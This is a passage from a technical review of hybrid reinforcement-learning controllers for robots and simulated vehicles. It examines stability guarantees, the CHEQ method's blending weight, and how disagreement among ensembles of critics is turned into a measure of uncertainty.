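*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated quadcopter that flies to a point and hovers. The learner is a deep Q-network whose actions are a finite list of feedback-gain sets, and it estimates a Q-value for each set. The method needs a full model of the vehicle because the controller uses the model to cancel the nonlinear dynamics, which leaves tracking errors that obey linear equations.

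The experiment compared four ways of choosing from the list, with 40 flights each, and no flight ended in an unsafe state. The learned policy earned an average reward of −1,873 and changed gains 27 times per flight. Choosing at random earned −2,353 with 987 changes. Some of that difference comes from the reward's penalty for each change. The experiment also did not test the best single set of gains, so it does not show that learning to switch is better than keeping that set throughout.

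The safety proof has a more serious gap. It shows that each set of gains is stable by itself, with its own Lyapunov matrix, but its conclusion is that all of them keep the state in one common safe set. The two-controller example shows why this doesn't follow. Even a single stable controller can let the state leave a ball around the target before returning, as the prior did when it took the state from (0, 1) to (4, 0).

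The 40 clean flights are reassuring, but they are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent. The random policy changed gains 987 times in flights of 1,000 simulation steps, so this list of gains seems to tolerate very fast switching. That count is hard to reconcile with the minimum time for which the simulation is supposed to hold each choice, unless the count adds up changes on separate axes. A designer could try to guarantee stability under switching by searching for one matrix that satisfies the Lyapunov condition for every set of gains. This is a routine convex calculation, but it may have no solution if the gains on the list differ widely.

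### Projecting the network's weights

Choosing from a list limits the learner to what the designer thought of. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* lets a neural network learn a continuous correction instead, and rejects the part of each training update that would break the prior's stability. ("Weights" here are the network's parameters and have nothing to do with λ.)

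The controller has the residual form, and the network's last layer starts at zero, so the hybrid is identical to the prior when training starts. The method switches the correction off very close to the target so that the target remains a resting point. The designer has to supply a Lyapunov function V for the prior and an invariant region in which V falls under the prior. The hybrid keeps the prior's stability if, everywhere in this region, its actions are within the actuator's limits, the next state is still in the region, and V falls by at least a chosen fraction of the decrease proven for the prior.

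Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient update for the network.
2. Run the updated controller on a set of test trajectories and measure how close it comes to breaking each condition.
3. Combine this measurement with those of recent updates to estimate which nearby parameter values are safe.
4. Replace the update with the closest one that the estimate permits.
5. Run the controller again. If it breaks a condition, make the estimate more cautious and repeat.

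The size of the calculation in step 4 depends on the number of stored updates and conditions, not on the size of the network, so it stays manageable for large networks.

The safety proof uses induction: the prior is safe, and every update preserves safety. But the induction depends on step 5, which checks a finite set of trajectories instead of every state in the region. The estimate in step 3 also relies on smoothness constants guessed from data. Step 2 runs the raw update before it is corrected. On a real machine, this would mean running a potentially unsafe controller to test whether it is safe, so in practice the method needs a simulator.

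Its control experiment deliberately trains the network to imitate a bad "expert", one that is too aggressive and has noise added to its actions. The system is a double integrator, a mass pushed along a line, with force limited to ±1. V is the total future cost of running the prior from a given state, a convenient choice because a designer can compute it by simulating the prior. The trained controller moved toward the expert's behaviour but still succeeded from the starting states where the prior succeeds, while the expert alone failed from a substantial part of them. The evidence is a plot of these starting states, without success rates, for a system with two state variables. The method is also conservative, since the projection can only trim an update and cannot supply a better direction.

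### Feeding the learner disturbances instead of states

A third construction needs no Lyapunov function. A learner can destabilise a stable loop only by reacting to the effects of its own actions, so this construction gives the learner a signal that its actions can't influence.

The small system shows how this works. With the actuator's limits ignored and the prior in place, it becomes

next x = 0.5x + v + w,

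where v is the learner's correction and w is an outside disturbance. A learner that reacts to the state with v = θx turns the factor 0.5 into 0.5 + θ, and the loop is unstable for any θ above 0.5. Now give the controller a copy of the model. After each step it subtracts the predicted state from the measured one, and the remainder is exactly w. Let the learner use v = θw, with the most recent w. If a single disturbance puts the state at 1, the next state is 0.5 + θ, and after that it halves at every step. This holds for every θ. With θ = −0.5 the learner removes the disturbance in one step. With θ = 10 it sends the state to 10.5, and the state still returns to zero, so the guarantee puts no limit on how far the state may travel on the way.

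*Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) proves the general result for nonlinear systems in discrete time. The system must already be stable or have a prior that stabilizes it. The loop then stays stable with any learner that is a stable operator, meaning a rule, with or without memory, that turns a disturbance of finite total size into a correction of finite total size. Conversely, every controller that keeps the loop stable corresponds to some such learner, so in principle the restriction does not limit performance.

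The idea goes back to the Youla parameterisation of the late 1970s, which covers linear systems. In that literature, Q is the name for the learner's part. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) notes that this Q is unrelated to Q-values.

Training such a learner by gradient descent requires a network that is a stable operator for every setting of its parameters. Furieri and colleagues use recurrent equilibrium networks, which have this property by design, so an engineer can stop training at any moment and still have a stable loop. They use the method to coordinate groups of mobile robots in simulation. In *Youla-REN*, Wang and Manchester (2021) use the same networks for systems with uncertain dynamics and obtain a stronger kind of stability, in which any two trajectories of the loop converge exponentially.

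The construction depends heavily on the model. If the real factor in the small system is 0.6 but the controller's model uses 0.5, the remainder contains a tenth of the previous state as well as the disturbance, so the learner reacts to its own past actions. The loop is then stable only for θ between −10 and 4, so θ = 10 makes it diverge. Furieri and colleagues prove more generally that if the model error has a known finite gain, limiting the learner's gain preserves stability. This is the disturbance argument again, except that the limit now depends on the size of the model error, loosening as the model improves and disappearing when it is exact.

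*Stabilizing reinforcement learning control* (Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the written model with recorded data. The method relies on Willems' lemma, by which one sufficiently varied recording of a linear system's inputs and outputs determines all its possible behaviour. A deep reinforcement learning agent searches over stable operators. A conference version, *A modular framework for stabilizing deep reinforcement learning control* (2023), tests the method on a simulated two-tank process. The method suits industrial plants with years of recordings and no good equations, but the lemma assumes linear dynamics, and noise in the recording acts as a model error.

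In this construction the learner receives a history of disturbances, whereas actors in standard reinforcement learning choose an action from the current state. *MAD* (2025) describes this difference as a source of new difficulties for training. To address them, it uses a stable operator to set the size of the correction and an ordinary network, which sees the state, to set its direction.

The main obstacle for many hybrid controllers is that the prior has to make the system stable from every state and for every bounded input, which is impossible for an unstable system with a limited actuator. In the small system with its limits restored, suppose the learner responds to one disturbance by requesting a large positive correction for three steps. The state goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, which puts it outside the recoverable set, and it never returns, even though the learner is a stable operator.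 *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback plus learnable* (2026) addresses this restriction, noting that earlier methods need a stable system, a globally stabilising controller or a state estimator that converges from anywhere. It describes all controllers that stabilise a system locally as a linear feedback plus a learnable nonlinear part. A local guarantee is more realistic for machines with limited actuators, but one still has to know how large the region is where it holds and what keeps the state inside that region while the learner explores.

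## Setting up the learning problem when the weight keeps changing

A hybrid controller executes a mix of the learner's proposed action and the prior's action, weighted by λ. If λ stayed the same, the learner could adapt to the prior's influence. But in a controller such as CHEQ, λ changes from step to step, so the same proposal has different effects at different times. In the small system at x = 1, the prior's action is −0.7. If the learner proposes +1 at λ = 0.2, the executed action is −0.36 and the state falls to 0.84. At λ = 0.8, the same proposal gives an executed action of 0.66 and the state rises to 1.86.

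The replay buffer prolongs the problem. In the racing experiments of Cramer and colleagues, it holds the last million transitions of a 1.5-million-step run, so at the end of training the learner is still using transitions from a third of the way through, when the weights may have been quite different. The designer has to decide which action to store and whether to store the weight with it.

### Three ways to record a step

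Cramer and colleagues compare three formulations:

| The learner learns from | Stored at each step | What the Q-value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The executed action | State, executed action, reward, next state | Return if the machine executes this action now and the learner's own actions, unblended, from then on |
| The proposed action, with the weight hidden | State, proposed action, reward, next state | Return if the learner proposes this action, averaged over whatever weights are in the buffer |
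| The proposed action, with the weight as an input | State, proposed action, weight, reward, next state | Return if the learner proposes this action at this weight |

Cheng et al. and Rana et al. both learn from the executed action. The machine's response to that action doesn't depend on λ, so transitions from every stage of training describe the same physics. But the actor searches for the action that the machine should execute, and the controller then blends that action with the prior's, so the machine executes a different action.

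The data also cover only part of the action range. If the prior outputs 0 and λ is 0.2, proposals between −1 and 1 produce executed actions only between −0.2 and 0.2, but training the actor requires Q-values over the full range. The critic has to extrapolate outside the narrow band, and the actor will tend to move toward actions whose values the critic overestimates. This mismatch between the actions in the data and the actions being evaluated is called distributional shift, and it can make training diverge.

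Learning from the proposed action avoids both problems by treating the prior and the blending as part of the environment. This works if λ is fixed or depends only on the state. If λ also changes during training, the environment changes with it, and the learner cannot detect the change.

CHEQ therefore gives both the actor and the critics λ as an input. Cramer and colleagues call λ a context variable and the resulting problem a contextualized hybrid Markov decision process. Its transition rule,

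p(s′, r | s, learner's action, λ),

stays the same throughout training, because a given weight always has the same effect. The rule that chooses the weight is outside the decision process and can change freely.

### A prior that always pushes left

Cramer and colleagues compared the formulations on a cart-pole whose prior applies a constant force to the left. The test is deliberately extreme because this prior can't balance the pole.

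At a fixed weight of 0.5, both formulations based on the proposed action learned to balance the pole, but the one based on the executed action failed. When the pole is upright and still, the best action to execute is no force, so the learner in the failed formulation proposes no force. The cart then receives half the prior's push, and the pole falls. To cancel the prior's push, the learner should propose an equal push to the right, but its data do not connect its proposals with their results.

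In the other test, λ rose linearly from 0 to 1, and only the learner with the weight as an input succeeded. To hold the pole still, the learner has to push right (1 − λ)/λ times as hard as the prior pushes, which is four times as hard at λ = 0.2, a quarter as hard at λ = 0.8 and not at all at λ = 1. A learner that can't observe the weight has to use one compromise push for all weights. Cramer and colleagues give a different reason for the failure of the learner trained on executed actions, which is the large distributional shift early on, when the weight was low. That learner never recovered, even though the mismatch shrinks as λ approaches 1.

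Recording the weight also limits the damage from early failures. If the prior pushed with half the maximum force, for example, no proposal could cancel it until λ reached 1/3. Until then, every learner would drop the pole and fill its buffer with failures. These failures count as evidence about low weights if the weight is recorded, but otherwise they also lower the Q-values of proposals that would work well later.

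The experiment shows these failures clearly, but a prior this bad exaggerates how much they matter in practice. Blending in the prior's action does little harm when that action is nearly right. Cheng and colleagues had a competent cart-pole prior and got good results from executed actions.

### The weight at the next step

The published CHEQ algorithm trains its critics toward the target

y = r + γ[min Q(s′, a′, λ) − α log π(a′|s′, λ)],

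where the actor picks a′ for state s′ and weight λ, and the minimum is over two critics drawn at random from the ensemble. The λ in this formula is the one stored with the current step. By the time the machine reaches s′, the controller has already computed a new weight, but the algorithm doesn't store it.

Future rewards depend on future weights, but the rule that sets the weights is outside the decision process, so the definition of the process alone doesn't determine the Q-value. CHEQ therefore treats the weight as constant. Q(s, a, λ) is the expected return if the learner proposes action a in state s and λ keeps its present value from then on. In effect, CHEQ trains one set of networks on a family of problems, each with a fixed weight.

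Fixing the weight keeps each learning problem the same while the critics, and the weights they produce, keep changing. If the software instead used the latest critics to recompute the next weight from the stored state, proposal and weight, the Q-values would shift whenever the critics' disagreement shifted. Training would also encourage the learner to choose proposals for their effect on the next weight, whether or not they were good driving.

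The approximation causes little error when λ changes slowly. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in racing, rewards matter over roughly the next 100 steps, so the target's assumption is nearly met if the weight holds steady for that long. An error that is the same for every proposal is also harmless, because it doesn't change which proposal the actor should prefer.

The approximation matters when the best proposal depends on which controller will be in charge next. Suppose a car approaches a bend at λ = 1. A fast entry has a return of 10 if the learner keeps control and 0 if the prior takes over, because the prior can't recover the car. A slow entry has a return of 8 either way. The slow entry is better if the chance of a handover is above 20 per cent, but the stored-weight target gives the fast one a higher value however likely a handover is.

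Crashes may not correct this preference. If the car crashes after a handover, the buffer records the penalty with the low weight at the time of the crash. The decision to enter fast was recorded at λ = 1, and its target uses the next state's value at λ = 1, as if the learner had stayed in control. The penalty affects the estimated value of that decision only to the extent that the network generalises from low weights to high ones. The learner therefore has little incentive to leave the car in a state from which the prior can recover.

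This could have contributed to CHEQ's few failures after handovers on unfamiliar tracks. Cramer and colleagues report no comparison of the two targets, so this is a conjecture. One could test it by training with each target and counting the crashes that follow a handover.

A rapidly fluctuating weight is the other difficult case. Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (*CHEQ-ing the Box*, 2025) applied CHEQ to a robot arm that polishes a curved workpiece, and found that the weight fluctuated strongly between steps early in training. On the real robot this made the tool chatter, so they averaged the uncertainty over ten steps. The smoother weight should also make the constant-weight assumption more accurate, although that was not the purpose.

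Learning a whole family of problems also had a drawback on the polishing robot. Each time the learner moved to a higher weight, the return dropped, and it recovered only once the learner had mastered that weight. The robot already polished well with λ around 0.2, and longer training at higher weights brought no further improvement, so the learner had used data on weights that the task did not need.

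### Giving earlier methods the weight as an input

If the formulation is useful in itself, it should also improve other adaptive methods. Cramer and colleagues tested this on the racing task by converting two such methods to learn from the proposed action and take the weight as an input. They converted CORE, by Cheng and colleagues, into C-CORE, and Bayesian Controller Fusion (BCF), by Rana and colleagues, into C-BCF.

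CORE already computes a single weight at each step, so converting it to C-CORE is simple. C-CORE reached a higher final return than CORE, trained more stably and left the track less often. It could also use a much wider range of weights. The parameter C sets how sharply the learner's weight falls as the critic's prediction error grows. CORE trained stably at C = 0.02, where a prediction error of 1 still leaves the learner with 88 per cent of the action, but it often left the track. C-CORE achieved high returns at C = 0.4 and 0.8. If its other settings match CORE's, the same error at those values leaves the learner with only 30 and 21 per cent, respectively.

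This pattern fits the explanation from the cart-pole. Near λ = 1 the proposed and executed actions are almost the same, so learning from the executed action does little harm. But the prior also has too little influence to prevent many failures.

The results for C-BCF are weaker. BCF computes a separate weight for each part of the action (steering, throttle and brake in the racing task). The contextualized form requires a single weight, so C-BCF uses their average. If the weights were 0.9 for steering and 0.3 for each pedal, C-BCF would use 0.5 for all three, giving the learner less influence over steering and more over the pedals. After tuning, C-BCF matched BCF's final return with fewer failures, but Cramer and colleagues conclude that the conversion only partially solved BCF's problem.

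Both conversions change the recorded action and add the weight input, so the results don't separate the two effects. CHEQ still had a higher return and fewer failures than either converted method, so the formulation accounts for only part of CHEQ's advantage. The rest presumably comes from the critic ensemble and the way it sets the weight.

### Including the blending in the update

The cart-pole comparison omits a better way to learn from executed actions. The critic can estimate the value of the executed action while the actor's update accounts for the blending. The actor then looks for the proposal that maximises

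Q(s, (1 − λ) × prior's action + λ × learner's action).

On the cart-pole at λ = 0.5, the critic would still assign the highest value to "no force", but the actor would now learn to propose the rightward push that results in no force after blending. The target also needs to use the blended action at the next state.

Several recent residual systems work this way, though they add the two actions instead of blending them. Ankile and colleagues and *Res-HIL* both train the actor on the value of the combined action. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two critics on a simulated block-lifting task with a robot arm. One critic received the combined action and the other received only the learner's correction. Both worked when the prior was a deterministic base policy, but only the critic that received the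 combined action worked when the base policy chose its actions partly at random.

The comparison supports CHEQ's diagnosis, although the remedy differs. A random base action has the same effect as a hidden weight because a critic that receives only the correction has no information about what the correction was combined with.

The method of Dodeja and colleagues also changes its combination rule during training. It adds the learner's correction only where the base policy is uncertain, and gradually lowers the uncertainty threshold toward zero. Its target, however, always includes the correction at the next state, so the Q-values are computed as if the learner will contribute at every future step. This resembles CHEQ's assumption of a constant weight, but it becomes true by the end of training.

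Learning from executed actions also makes it easier to use human help. When a person takes over the robot in *Res-HIL*, the critics can learn directly from the person's action. Training a critic on proposals would require first computing the proposal that would have produced that action. With a prior output of 0 and λ = 0.2, a human action of 0.5 corresponds to a proposal of 2.5, which is outside an output range of ±1.

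However, small corrections are hard for the critic to detect. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that the base action can be much larger than the correction in the critic's input, which makes good corrections hard to distinguish from bad ones. If the controller scales corrections by 0.1, changing a correction from −1 to 1 changes the executed action by only 0.2. CHEQ's critics receive the proposal at full scale, but the proposal still has little effect on the return when its weight is low, and no effect when a safety filter overrides it.

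None of these residual systems varies a continuous weight, so they do not show whether CHEQ's formulation is best for that case. A fair comparison would be with a design that uses a critic of executed actions, includes the blending in both the critic's target and the actor's update, and gives the actor the weight as an input. This design might need less data, because different proposals at different weights often lead to the same executed action, and the critic could learn about that action from any of them. But the return would still depend on later weights, so it would also need an assumption about them.

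## Estimating what the learner does not know with several value functions

CHEQ's learner receives the weight λ as an input, so something else has to set λ. Setting it requires an estimate of how reliable the learner's Q-values are in the current situation, which a single critic can't provide. A critic can assign an action a value of 10 whether it has trained on thousands of similar situations or on none.

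Several critics that start from different random weights can provide such an estimate. Take a very simple critic for a racing car,

Q = a + b × wetness of the track,

and train it only on dry tracks, where the return is 10. Wetness is always 0 in these data, so b has no effect on the predictions and training never changes it. Three critics with different starting values will all learn a = 10, but each keeps its initial b, say −2, 0 and 2. On a dry track they all predict 10. At a wetness of 0.5 they predict 9, 10 and 11, and at a wetness of 1 they predict 8, 10 and 12.

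Neural networks are more complicated but behave similarly. Training brings the critics' estimates together where data are plentiful, while elsewhere the estimates still partly depend on the initial weights. The spread is a sign of missing data, but it doesn't give the size or direction of the error. The true return on the wet track might be 3, for example. The spread also doesn't measure risk in general. If gusts of wind blow the car off a certain bend half the time, critics with enough data from that bend will still agree on its average return.

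### One step of training

CHEQ combines two earlier methods. The masks, which give each critic a slightly different set of data, come from bootstrapped DQN, the subject of *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). The critic updates come from REDQ, which Chen, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (2021). With the settings that Cramer and colleagues used, one step goes as follows:

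1. Run the hybrid controller for one step and store the transition, including the learner's proposal and the weight.
2. For each of the five critics, draw a 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise a 0. Store these five numbers, the mask, with the transition. A critic with a 0 will never train on it.
3. Draw a batch of 256 transitions from the replay buffer and pick two of the five critics at random.
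4. Compute one target per transition, using the formula in the previous section with the lower of the two chosen critics' values at the next state.
5. Move every critic toward these targets, leaving out the transitions that its mask excludes.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the chosen number of updates is complete, either 1 or 20. Then update the actor once, toward proposals with a higher average value over all five critics.

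The values in step 4 come from slowly updated copies of the critics, so the target changes gradually. After each update, a copy's new weights should be 99.5 per cent its old weights and 0.5 per cent the current critic's. CHEQ's published pseudocode swaps these two shares, apparently by mistake, so a builder should follow REDQ's version.

The masks are fairly mild, since about a third of all transitions reach all five critics and any two critics share most of their data. A mask rate of 0.5 would correspond to the "double-or-nothing" bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates uncertainty by refitting a model to randomly reweighted data. A rate of 1 gives a plain ensemble. Masks may matter less than initial weights. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) notes that the mask rate made no difference to the performance of bootstrapped DQN, and *Shared Learning* (2017) notes that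 separate initial weights mattered more than separate data. Both statements are about the learner's performance, so they don't settle whether masks make disagreement among the critics a better measure of uncertainty.

### Why the target uses the lower of two values

An actor is trained to make proposals with high estimated values, so it tends to choose ones that the critic overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. The higher estimate is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5. The critic then uses this inflated value to update its estimate for the preceding step, and the excess accumulates. With a discount factor of 0.99, an excess of 0.5 at every step adds up to almost 50.

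Taking the lower of two critics' estimates for each action counters this. An action's estimate is then 11 only if both critics overestimate it, which happens a quarter of the time. The higher of the two actions' estimates now averages 9.875, slightly below the true value. Using the lowest of five critics' estimates would lower that average to about 9.12, and underestimates accumulate too.

Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Taking the minimum over more critics lowers the expected error from positive (overestimation) to negative (underestimation), but the total number of critics in the ensemble does not affect it. A designer can therefore enlarge the ensemble to get a steadier average without making the target more pessimistic. The proof assumes that the critics' errors are independent and average zero, which is only roughly true of critics that learn from the same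 targets.

The correction matters most with many updates per step. Frequent updates extract more from each transition but give overestimates more chances to compound. On a simulated four-legged robot, SAC with 20 updates per step learned poorly, and its bias fluctuated during training. REDQ, with ten critics, a subset of two and the same 20 updates, underestimated values by a small, nearly constant amount and learned much faster. The bias was much more stable with five critics than with two.

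Chen and colleagues also report that the standard deviation of REDQ's bias stayed close to zero for most of training. This standard deviation measures how much the error of the critics' average varies across states, not how much the critics disagree.

### Computing the disagreement

Suppose the five critics value the learner's current proposal at 10.02, 10.10, 9.95, 10.20 and 9.98. Their mean is 10.05, and the deviations from it are −0.03, 0.05, −0.10, 0.15 and −0.07. The squares of these add up to 0.0408. CHEQ divides by the number of critics and takes the root:

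u = √(0.0408 / 5) ≈ 0.090.

Some software libraries divide by four instead of five by default, which gives 0.101. The 12 per cent difference matters if the designer chose the limits on u with one formula and the controller uses the other.

Five critics is also a small sample. If their values were independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.09, u would fall between about 0.03 and 0.13 in 95 per cent of cases. A moderate change in u between consecutive steps may therefore mean very little.

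In CHEQ's racing task, these numbers can be read as speeds. The reward at each step is 0.01 times the car's forward speed in metres per second, minus penalties for hitting or leaving the edge of the track. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards of a car at constant speed add up to 100 times the reward for one step. The Q-value is therefore roughly the car's average future speed, ignoring penalties and SAC's bonus for randomness. If the critics' Q-values are about 10, they predict an average of about 10 m/s, and a u of 0.09 means that they differ by about 0.09 m/s.

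A limit on u that suits this task would thus be arbitrary in another. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour would multiply the rewards by 3.6, and differences that come from fitting different data would grow by the same factor, but differences left over from the initial weights need not grow. In the wet-track example, multiplying all returns by ten changes a from 10 to 100 but leaves the spread of b as it was, even though a typical error would be ten times as large. A designer who changes the reward or the discount factor therefore has to set the limits again.

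Dividing the spread by the mean would remove the units. Hoel and colleagues did this in 2020 in a driving system that switches to a safe action when uncertainty is high. But when Q-values are near zero, as they can be in tasks with both rewards and penalties, even a small spread can give a large ratio. A spread of 0.09 is 0.9 per cent of a mean of 10.05 but 90 per cent of a mean of 0.1.

### Agreement caused by a shared target

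*UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) explains that Bootstrapped DQN gives each critic its own target, computed from that critic's value at the next state. CHEQ took its masks from Bootstrapped DQN but uses REDQ's target, which is the same for all critics. As a result, the critics' estimates of a state's value can agree even when they depend on guesswork.

Suppose the car often passes through state A, on the straight before a bend, and then reaches state B at the start of the bend. The actor recently began to prefer a proposal at B that the car has never tried there. The five critics value it at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, so u is 2.8. If we ignore discounting and the reward between A and B, critics with separate targets would learn the same five values for A, and u would be 2.8 there too. With REDQ's target, they all learn the average of the lower value in a random pair, which is 8. At A, u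 then shrinks to almost zero, even though the value of 8 comes entirely from guesses about B.

For a hybrid controller, this affects when the handover happens. Disagreement that appears only at B may come too late for the prior to recover the car, whereas separate targets would produce it at A. This could be another reason for the few crashes after handovers on unfamiliar tracks, but Cramer and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of target. The problem is probably reduced because the learner's inputs include the next 60 metres of the centre line, so an unfamiliar bend makes the state unfamiliar before the car reaches it.

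*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) analysed shared targets in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner trains on a fixed dataset and can't try out its own actions. For idealised, infinitely wide networks, the paper's equations imply that the spread under a shared target depends only on how unfamiliar the current state and action are. Under separate targets, the spread also depends on the states and actions that would follow.

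Their main concern was a common method that makes the learner cautious by subtracting disagreement from the value. With a shared target, this penalty can turn into a bonus. They generated 1,000 small random datasets, discarded an unstated number of runs in which the calculation could diverge, and found a bonus for at least one state and action in 221 of the rest. The proportion among the runs they kept was therefore at least 22 per cent.

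Their experiments also favour separate targets, at least on hard tasks. In one benchmark, a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze using recordings of undirected wandering. On the two versions of the largest maze, 64 critics with separate targets scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method. Versions with shared targets, which differed by only two lines of code, failed completely on the maze tasks.

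On easier running tasks, four critics that shared the lowest value as their target did as well as four with separate targets. With 64 critics, the shared version got much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. Excessive pessimism alone could explain this drop, without false agreement. The lowest of four values is on average about one standard deviation below the mean, and the lowest of 64 is about 2.3 below, according to an approximation used by An, Moon and colleagues (2021) in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*.

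These results don't carry over directly to CHEQ, because it takes the minimum over two critics regardless of ensemble size and its learner keeps collecting data. Once the car tries the new proposal at B, the critics can correct their values at B and then at A. The false agreement should therefore be worst soon after the policy changes and in places the learner rarely visits, which are also the situations where the controller most needs a reliable u.

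Giving each of CHEQ's critics its own target would be easy but would remove the protection against overestimation. Ghasemipour and colleagues replace that protection by training the actor on the critics' mean minus a multiple of their spread. A designer could also train a second ensemble with separate targets, use it only to measure disagreement, and keep training the actor with the REDQ critics. This would double the number of critics, and the designer would have to test whether it improves the handovers.

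### Making the critics differ

Critics can also agree too closely about actions near the data. Suppose two critics have learned the same value for a steering command of 0.2, and both predict that the value rises by 3 per unit of steering. At 0.3 they both predict an increase of 0.3, so they agree exactly even though neither has data on that command. If their slopes were 3 and −1, their predictions would differ by 0.4.

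An and colleagues found this kind of alignment in offline training. Performance was worse when the critics' slopes with respect to the action were more alike. They added a training term that penalises similar slopes at the recorded actions. On simulated hopping tasks, a plain ensemble needed 200 to 500 critics to reach its best results, while fewer than 50 were enough with the added term. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says plain ensembles often need to be large for stable performance.

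This standard is probably too harsh for CHEQ, which uses five critics. The datasets that required hundreds of critics came from policies that had stopped learning, so the recorded actions were fairly uniform. On datasets taken from the replay buffer of a learner in training, An and colleagues needed five critics or fewer. CHEQ trains on such a buffer, and the changing weight makes the executed actions more varied still.

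The initial weights matter too. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes, as An and colleagues describe it, a randomly initialised ensemble that reflects the idea of a Bayesian prior, a range of guesses held before seeing data. This prior is unrelated to the control prior. The initial values of b had this role in the wet-track example. If all three critics had started with b = 0, they would all have predicted a return of 10 however wet the track was. The spread of the initial weights is therefore a design decision, even when the designer accepts the software's default.

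### How well disagreement predicts error

As a basic check, An and colleagues trained ten critics on recordings of a half-trained running robot and compared the critics' spread for the recorded actions with their spread for random ones. The spread was larger for random actions throughout training, as the theory predicts. But random actions are easy to recognise as unfamiliar, and the comparison doesn't show that a larger spread goes with a larger error.

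Cramer and colleagues' evidence comes from conditions closer to actual use. On unfamiliar tracks, disagreement rose in difficult new bends, and it also rose in all eight of the failed runs described earlier. This is encouraging, but a signal that detects only 70 per cent of dangerous situations would have about a 6 per cent chance of detecting all eight. Cramer and colleagues did not compare u with the actual error of the Q-values.

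Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, also use disagreement as a measure of uncertainty and judge it by the learner's reward. They subtract a multiple of the critics' spread from the target. On six simulated movement tasks, their best setting raised the average return of SAC by 18.8 per cent and that of TD3, a related algorithm, by 18.5 per cent. They ran five random seeds and averaged the best score from each, which tends to overstate a method's performance. The gains suggest that extra caution where critics disagree helps learning. But the penalty could reduce overestimation even if the spread does not accurately predict the error in any particular state. The critics also share a target, although Soffair and Katz describe them as independently trained.

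A designer can test the relationship directly by extending the procedure that Chen and colleagues used to measure bias:

1. Run the trained controller on unfamiliar tracks with λ held constant, because CHEQ's Q-values assume a constant weight.
2. At each state, record u and the critics' average value.
3. Add up the discounted rewards that actually followed, including SAC's bonus for randomness, over at least 460 steps. Beyond that point the discount factor has fallen below 1 per cent.
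4. Compare the difference between the predicted and actual returns with u, and count the large errors that occurred while u was low.

The count in step 4 matters more than the overall correlation. Some unnecessary handovers are acceptable, but a large error with low disagreement leaves the learner in charge when it should not be. Repeating each run from the same state and averaging the returns would help separate the critics' errors from ordinary randomness. The designer should also repeat the test at several values of λ, since the critics may have much less data for some values than for others.

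### Computing cost

Adding critics or updates increases computation time. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, measured the time for one control step followed by 20 updates. On the four-legged robot task, SAC with its two critics took 0.89 seconds and REDQ with ten took 2.34 seconds. Newer graphics cards are much faster than the old one they used, but a real robot that has to act many times a second still can't wait for 20 updates between actions, so training has to run in the background or between episodes.

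The number of critics need not be the main reason training is slow. An and colleagues ran 500 critics in parallel on a newer graphics card. This took 44.1 seconds per 1,000 updates, about twice SAC's 21.4, and raised memory use from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes. Five critics should add little time if the software evaluates them together instead of one after another. The 20 updates per step are harder to speed up because each one starts from the result of the previous one.

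After training, CHEQ also needs its critics, whereas an ordinary actor-critic method needs only the actor. Evaluating five small networks once per control step takes little compute compared with training them.

Cheaper substitutes let the critics share parts of one network. Ghasemipour and colleagues measured training speed relative to a single critic:

| Type of ensemble | 4 critics | 64 critics |
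|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Shared weights with a small adjustment for each critic | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| One network with several inputs and outputs | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| One network with a separate last layer for each critic | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The savings are large for 64 critics but modest for four. On the maze tasks, the shared networks failed with most settings, though some did well on easier tasks. Separate networks are therefore the safer choice for about five small critics.

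Hiraoka and colleagues replaced REDQ's ten critics with two that use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. One step with 20 updates took 0.95 seconds, close to SAC's time, and the learner matched REDQ's performance overall. Dropout is therefore a good way to speed up learning with many updates per step. A designer who wants to set λ from the disagreement between such critics would first have to check that disagreement against actual errors, because the learner can match REDQ's return without its critics having the same spread on unfamiliar states.

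## Turning disagreement into the learner's weight

CHEQ uses the critics' disagreement u to set a new learner's weight λ at every control step. Each episode starts at the lowest weight, 0.2, and each step goes as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action for the current state and weight, and the prior computes its own action.
2. The controller blends the two actions using the current weight.
3. The machine executes the blended action.
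4. The five critics estimate the value of the learner's proposal at that state and weight, and the controller computes u from their estimates.
5. The controller uses u to set the weight for the next step.

In the pseudocode by Cramer and colleagues, the controller computes u just before the machine moves. The result is the same, because u affects only the next weight.

The rule in step 5 is piecewise linear. If u is below 0.03, the next λ is 1.0, and if u is above 0.15, it is 0.2. In between,

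next λ = 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.15 − u) / 0.12.

For u = 0.09, this gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A change of 0.01 in u moves the weight by almost 0.07. By the previous section's calculation, when the underlying spread is 0.09, chance alone could put the u of five critics anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.13, which corresponds to weights from 1.0 down to 0.33.

In the racing task, the learner falls to its lowest weight when the critics' estimates, expressed as average speeds, differ by only 0.15 m/s for a car averaging 10 m/s.

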